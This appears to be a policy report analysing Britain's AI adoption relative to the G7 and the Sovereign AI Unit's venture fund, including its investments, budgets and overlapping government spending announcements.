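Any such estimate depends heavily on how widely and deeply firms use AI. Suppose AI can help with a third of all work and saves a fifth of the time on it. If half the economy used it that fully, the saving would be 1/3 × 1/5 × 1/2, or about 3% of working time. If only a tenth did, it would be 0.7%. ONS's finding that few firms use AI extensively makes the largest estimates for 2030 look unlikely. However, the OECD's range could turn out to be too low, because its work dates from 2025 and AI has improved and spread to more firms quickly since then.

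### The fastest adopter in the G7

In March 2026 Rachel Reeves, then Chancellor, set the aim of making Britain the fastest adopter of AI in the G7, according to techUK's *Chancellor’s AI Adoption Summit and Government’s AI Adoption Package*. The G7 is the UK, the United States, Canada, France, Germany, Italy and Japan.

The best comparison is probably one by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, which combined similar surveys from several countries. The ONS reports that 43% of American workers used generative AI in their jobs in early 2026, compared with about 36% in the UK and lower shares in France, Germany and Italy. The National Bureau of Economic Research also put the United States ahead, with 78% of firms using AI, compared with 71% in the UK. Intuit found British small businesses ahead of American ones, but its figures are much higher than official ones, so they are weak evidence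 of a British lead.

The government made a more modest claim about firms, describing the UK's rate of business adoption as "comparable" with those of Germany, the Netherlands and Belgium. On this evidence, Britain ranks second in AI use by workers among the five G7 countries in the St. Louis comparison, but is less clearly ahead of its European neighbours in use by firms.

These figures show how many people and firms use AI, but "fastest" in the ministers' aim might refer to how quickly that number is rising. A country that starts far behind could have the fastest growth in AI use and still have the lowest use. Ministers did not choose a measure or a deadline when they repeated the aim in June. The ONS plans to decide by March 2027 what it most needs to measure about AI.

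## State investment in British AI companies

Clifford asked in recommendation 50, the last in the Plan, for a new government unit that would give Britain a share in making AI, so that it would not just use AI bought from abroad. The government set up the Sovereign AI Unit in response and gave it up to £500 million. In April 2026 it relaunched the unit as a venture capital fund, which buys shares in young companies in the hope that a few will become very valuable. By late November the fund had invested in at least eight companies. Its stakes are small next to what private investors put into some of the same companies, and its original budget would probably not pay for the development of one leading AI model.

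### "An AI maker, not an AI taker"

A British law firm that uses an American chatbot may get more work done, but it pays an American company, which also decides how the model behaves, what it costs and who may use it. Clifford wanted some of the companies that make these models to be British.

He thought the state could help because it controls things that private investors don't. The new unit could buy stakes in companies, give them computing time and access to data, and recruit founders to build their businesses in Britain.

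Rachel Reeves made a similar case as Chancellor. According to the UK government's *UK will win AI race as Chancellor sets out economic big choices*, she planned to warn against leaving AI to countries "whose values may differ from ours" or to a market run by "a super-wealthy few".

It is difficult to decide what makes a company British. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London and employs many of the country's best researchers, but it has belonged to Google since 2014. Britain gets jobs and expertise from the company, but Google, based in California, takes the profits and makes the final decisions. A unit that helps companies start in Britain therefore does only part of what Clifford wanted, unless those companies also stay independent.

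### The first year

The unit bought no shares in its first year, as far as the progress report shows. It supported three projects instead:

- **OpenBind** received £8 million to start building a dataset on how drug-like molecules attach to proteins, which AI models can learn from.
- **MACE**, a University of Cambridge model that simulates how atoms behave in different materials, received time on public supercomputers.
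- **The Encode Fellowship** places AI specialists in British science laboratories. The unit helped to expand it. Pillar VC, an investment firm, runs it with ARIA, the research agency that Clifford chaired at the time.

These were sensible uses of public money, because no single investor has much reason to pay for a dataset or scientific model that many companies and universities can share. But the spending had little to do with owning frontier AI companies.

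### How the fund chooses companies

James Wise, a partner at the venture capital firm Balderton Capital, chairs the unit. Joséphine Kant, who used to work at the American start-up programme Y Combinator, leads its investments. In her launch speech, *Tech Secretary launches Sovereign AI* (Kendall, 2026), Liz Kendall promised that an investment committee would decide whom to back "free from political interference".

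The fund usually invests £1 million to £10 million at a time, alongside private investors and on the same terms. Wise described its purpose as backing companies "we believe are national priorities and on commercial terms", according to Tech.eu's *Sovereign AI moving at speed “Craig David would blush at”* (2026).

Those two aims can conflict. Private investors will probably fund a company that looks profitable without the state's help. A company that matters to the country but looks unprofitable needs the state more, but a fund that invests on commercial terms should turn it down. Investing alongside private firms protects taxpayers from officials' bad guesses, since somebody else has to risk money on the same company. But the fund then mostly backs companies that could already raise money, so its investment adds less than it appears to.

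The stronger argument for the fund is that it offers things a private investor can't:

| What a company can get | Terms | What the state gets |
|---|---|---|
| Investment | Usually £1 million to £10 million | Shares, which may rise or fall in value |
| Supercomputer time | Up to 1 million GPU-hours, free | In some cases, first refusal on a later investment |
| Government contracts | Up to £100 million across all companies | New AI tools for public services and defence |
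| Grants for datasets and automated laboratories | About £1 million to £9 million each in the first round | Resources that other British firms can use |
| Visas | Ten free to begin with, each decided within a working day | Skilled staff who work in Britain |

The fund allocates supercomputer time according to applicants' importance to the country, technical quality, growth plans and need for computing power. Kendall also offered to pay the legal fees of start-ups that want to become British companies, which is the fund's closest equivalent to Clifford's idea of recruiting founders.

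The contracts come from a competition that the Treasury announced in *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services* (HM Treasury, 2026). The first challenges concern the NHS, defence, more efficient computing and the safe use of AI agents. Only start-ups and small or medium-sized firms registered in the UK can take part, and they keep the intellectual property, according to Sovereign AI's *Offer Beyond Investment*. A government customer may be worth more to a young company than another investor, because it gives other customers a reason to trust the product.

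A right of first refusal gives the fund the first chance to invest when a company next raises money. By April the fund had agreed five of these. The UK government's *AI firms pioneering drug discovery, cheaper supercomputing and more get first backing* says they ensure that the public "captures value" from the free computing. This overstates the benefit, because such a right normally lets the holder buy at the price other investors would pay. If the free computing helps a company do well, its shares become more expensive, and the fund has to pay the higher price. The state would do better if it received some shares in exchange for the computing.

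### What it has bought

The fund has made at least eight investments, seven of which are listed in the table. The UK government's *Sovereign AI invests in UK startup reinventing AI chips* describes OLIX as the fifth, and three more followed in November.

| Company | Announced in 2026 | What it does | Size of the funding round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Callosum | April | Software that lets different types of chip work together | – |
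| Ineffable Intelligence | By May | AI that learns from its own experience rather than from human data | – |
| Isomorphic Labs | By May | Uses AI to design medicines | – |
| OLIX | July | Chips for running AI models | At least £100 million or $100 million ("nine-figure") |
| Potential Sciences | November | Simulates chemistry from the laws of physics to help design medicines | At least £10 million or $10 million ("eight-figure") |
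| Fractile | November | Faster and more efficient AI chips | Over £500 million |
| Agon | November | A "virtual battlefield" for testing defence AI | $70 million |

The fund keeps the size of each stake secret, which is normal in venture capital but makes it hard for taxpayers to judge the price. Eight stakes at the usual maximum of £10 million each would have cost £80 million over about seven months, or 16% of the original budget.

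Three of the seven companies work on chips or the software that co-ordinates them. Ineffable Intelligence has perhaps the best-known founder, David Silver, who led research at Google DeepMind on reinforcement learning, in which an AI system improves by trial and error. Isomorphic Labs is a stranger choice for a fund meant to reduce Britain's reliance on foreign technology giants, because Alphabet, Google's parent company, founded it.

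The difference a stake makes depends on the company's size. Wise's argument that the fund can change a company's course is plausible for Potential Sciences, which is at an early stage. It is much less plausible for Fractile, which the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm* (2026) values at over £5 billion. A £10 million investment would be at most 2% of the money Fractile was raising and would buy less than 0.2% of the company. The British Business Bank, another public investor, also took part, so the state's combined share may be larger.

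Agon falls between the two. Investors valued it at $450 million, according to the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and National Security Strategic Investment Fund backing British autonomous defence* (2026), so £10 million would buy about 3% of the company.

In May the fund wrote that it usually invested early, "where our backing can have an outsized impact". It now advertises support from "Pre-Seed to Growth" on its website, which covers almost every stage before a company lists on the stock market. Later investments are safer, and backing well-known companies attracts more publicity, but these companies need the state's money less.

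Support with computing has spread more slowly. Six start-ups received supercomputer time in April, when the fund was in talks with around 30 others. By the end of July the fund had supported 11 companies. Five of them had sold it shares, leaving six, the same number that had received computing time in April. Strain on the public machines may partly explain the slow growth.

### Compared with private investment

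Private investors put far more money into British AI companies than the government does, and the amount has grown quickly:

| Year | Investment raised by UK AI firms | Growth on the previous year |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | £2.6 billion | – |
| 2024 | £3.3 billion | 27% |
| 2025 | £6.0 billion | 82% |

The UK government summarised these figures in January 2026 as "52% annual growth". Investment did not grow by 52% in either year. The figure is a compound rate, the steady yearly growth that would have taken investment from £2.6 billion to £6.0 billion in two years:

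√(6.0 ÷ 2.6) = 1.52, or 52% a year.

The calculation is correct, but it doesn't show that most of the increase came in the second year. It is also a poor guide to the future, because it uses only three years of data and a few very large deals can change a year's total.

The fund's original £500 million is about 8% of what private investors provided in 2025, and the fund will spend it over several years. Computer Weekly (2026) quoted DSIT as saying that AI start-ups raised more than half of the 2025 total in the first three months of 2026. That is over £3 billion, so at that pace private investors provide the fund's original budget about every two weeks.

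Not all of the £500 million seems to be for shares, either. In April the government described a £282 million offer for research and development. The International Trade Administration's *UK AI Sovereign Fund Grant* (2026), an American government note for exporters, describes a planned programme of up to $215 million (about £160 million) for datasets and laboratories. That programme and the £100 million for government contracts account for nearly all of the £282 million. If the £282 million comes out of the £500 million, about £218 million is left for investments, enough for 22 stakes at the usual maximum.

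Private investment grew this fast before the fund bought its first shares, so a general shortage of money can't be the main reason for the fund. Supporters make a narrower argument. In *From investment to sovereignty* (Sovereign AI, 2026), the fund says British companies too often have to raise money abroad. Foreign investors may later want a company to move closer to them or sell itself to a larger one. A British investor with a small stake can argue against that but usually can't prevent it.

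### The cost of a leading model

The fund is much too small to create a British competitor to OpenAI or Anthropic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2023 that training its GPT-4 model had cost more than $100 million, or about £75 million. Leading models have since become far more expensive to train.

The Plan's assumptions about computing give a rough idea of how much more. If the computing needed to train a leading model grows fourfold a year, and each pound buys about 1.5 times as much computing every year, the cost of training rises about 2.6 times a year. Four years after OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in 2022, the cost would be almost 50 times as high, or around £3.6 billion. The fund's original budget would cover about a seventh of that, and a £10 million stake about 0.3%.

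The true cost could easily be half or twice this estimate, which leaves out salaries and failed experiments. Even at half the estimate, the fund could not pay for one such model, though it could have paid for several like GPT-4. The fund hopes to find companies that would need much less money because they have found cheaper ways to train models. Cursive, which received computing time in April, is trying to build AI agents that keep learning after their release.

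### The October 2026 package

By the autumn, ministers were under pressure to do more. The Council for Science and Technology, which advises the Prime Minister, urged the government to draw up an AI sovereignty plan and warned that Britain could otherwise become a "high-value AI customer", as Daws (2026) reported in *Council for Science and Technology urges UK AI sovereignty plan*.

On 24 October the Treasury announced a package of more than £600 million, four days before John Healey's first Budget. Its largest items are:

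- £165 million for defence against biological threats, including a £100 million laboratory
- £120 million more for the AI Security Institute
- £70 million for a centre that looks for weaknesses in the computer systems of essential services
- £60 million for a "National Cyber Shield" that uses AI agents
- £60 million more for the Sovereign AI Unit's fund.

The first four items, all for security, add up to £415 million, about two-thirds of the £600 million. Adding the fund's £60 million brings the list to £475 million. That leaves at least £125 million for everything else, including chip design in Edinburgh, an AI centre in Manchester and £10 million a year for research on jobs. The chip money could matter a good deal to the companies the fund has chosen, because designing an advanced chip takes years of specialist work before a company has anything to sell.

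HM Treasury presented the package as a way to cut Britain's dependence on other countries, but the biological laboratory also shows how hard that is. The laboratory will receive up to £200 million in credits for using AI models from OpenAI and Anthropic. That maximum is twice what the government is spending on the laboratory.

According to Koopman's *Budget 2026* (2026), the total rose to more than £700 million on Budget day. The additions included £40 million for a unit to deal with AI agents that escape their controls.

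Official figures for the fund differ. The Treasury gave the increase as £60 million, and Koopman reported the same figure from the Budget. Four weeks later, the Cabinet Office said in its announcement about Agon that the Chancellor had added £140 million. The fund's website now gives its size as "£600M+". The larger increase fits that better, because it would bring the fund to £640 million rather than £560 million.

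### Which sums overlap

Ministers have announced several larger amounts as well, and some include others:

| Amount | What it is | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| £500 million | The fund's original budget | Part of the £2.5 billion |
| £2.5 billion | Support for AI and quantum computing | Includes the fund |
| £1.1 billion | An "AI sovereignty plan" | May include money already promised for Edinburgh |
| Over £600 million | Package of 24 October | Mostly or entirely part of the £700 million |
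| Over £700 million | AI measures in the Budget | Includes the October package |

The rows add up to £5.4 billion, but this counts some money twice. Lewis Silkin's *Sovereign AI fund promises fast tracked visas for global AI talent* (2026) includes the £500 million in the £2.5 billion, and the Budget total includes the measures announced four days earlier. Without these two overlaps, the total is about £4.3 billion.

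The £1.1 billion is the hardest sum to classify as new or existing money. SC Media UK's *Breaking Down The UK Government's AI Sovereignty Plan* reports that £750 million of it is for a national AI supercomputer and British chips. In 2025, the government had already promised up to £750 million for the Edinburgh supercomputer. The matching figures suggest that some or all of this is the same money, although the earlier sum was for the supercomputer alone. If it is all the same, the new money in the table falls to about £3.5 billion. The chip design funding in the October package could also overlap with the £1.1 billion.

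Only the fund's £560 million to £640 million is clearly for the unit Clifford recommended, and part of that pays for grants and contracts.

### Back British firms, specialise or buy abroad?

UKAI, a trade body for more than 270 AI businesses, wants the government to go much further. Its chief executive, Tim Flagg, welcomed the Plan, the fund and the government's AI Hardware Plan but complained that "nothing joins them together". *Tech bosses warn chancellor UK risks surrendering to foreign AI giants* (Koopman, 2026) reports his warning that Britain could become a "vassal state". UKAI's members would benefit from more public money, but the weakness it describes is real. UKAI said a recent failure at Google Cloud had disrupted banks, businesses and courts.

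Governments can also cut off supply, as the American export controls on Anthropic's models showed in June 2026. MPs have warned that Britain "may not be able to count on its allies" for critical technology, according to SC Media UK.

The case for buying abroad is that the best models are American, and a British firm forced to use a worse one would lose some of the benefit of AI. Tristan Shortland, of the technology company Infinity Group, told SC Media UK that sovereignty "doesn't automatically create capability". A business can also protect itself without a British supplier by keeping its data in the UK, designing its systems to switch between models, or running an open-weight model on its own computers. Two of the start-ups that received computing time help with this. Doubleword lets organisations run models inside their own secure systems, and Cosine's coding tools for defence customers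 need no outside connection.

Alwin Magimay of PA Consulting pointed out in the same article that these measures have a limit. They keep a company running, but the UK still depends on another country if that country controls the most capable models. A hospital could carry on with an older model during a dispute, but a team using one to defend a bank might not be able to stop hackers who have the newest.

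The fund's answer is to specialise in areas where Britain is already strong, which it calls a "sovereign edge", rather than build a "sovereign wall" across every part of the industry. If companies around the world needed British chips, other governments would have a reason not to cut Britain off. When the fund invested in OLIX, Kanishka Narayan said, "Countries that build chips will build leverage." The government calculated that 5% of a trillion-dollar chip market would bring in $50 billion a year, though the figure is not a forecast.

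Specialising is the most realistic choice for Britain, which can't match American spending and gains too much from foreign AI to do without it. Arm, the Cambridge company whose designs are in most of the world's smartphones, shows that a British firm can become hard to replace. But such a firm can still be sold abroad, as Arm was to the Japanese company SoftBank in 2016. Chip designers also usually rely on factories abroad, so success would replace one kind of foreign dependence with another.

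However, the fund is fairly broad. Its website lists six priorities: computing, new types of AI model, health, scientific discovery, safety, and AI for robots and industry. It had five in May, and the Budget added the sixth. If the £640 million were divided equally, each priority would get about £107 million, a fifth of what Fractile raised in a single round.

Policy Connect, a think tank, argued that leadership would take "a great deal more than a £500m fund", starting with forward-looking legislation. The law may matter more than the fund's shares if a foreign company tries to buy a successful company the fund has backed. A shareholder with 0.2% of Fractile could not stop a sale. Ministers could block one on security grounds under the National Security and Investment Act 2021 without owning any shares.
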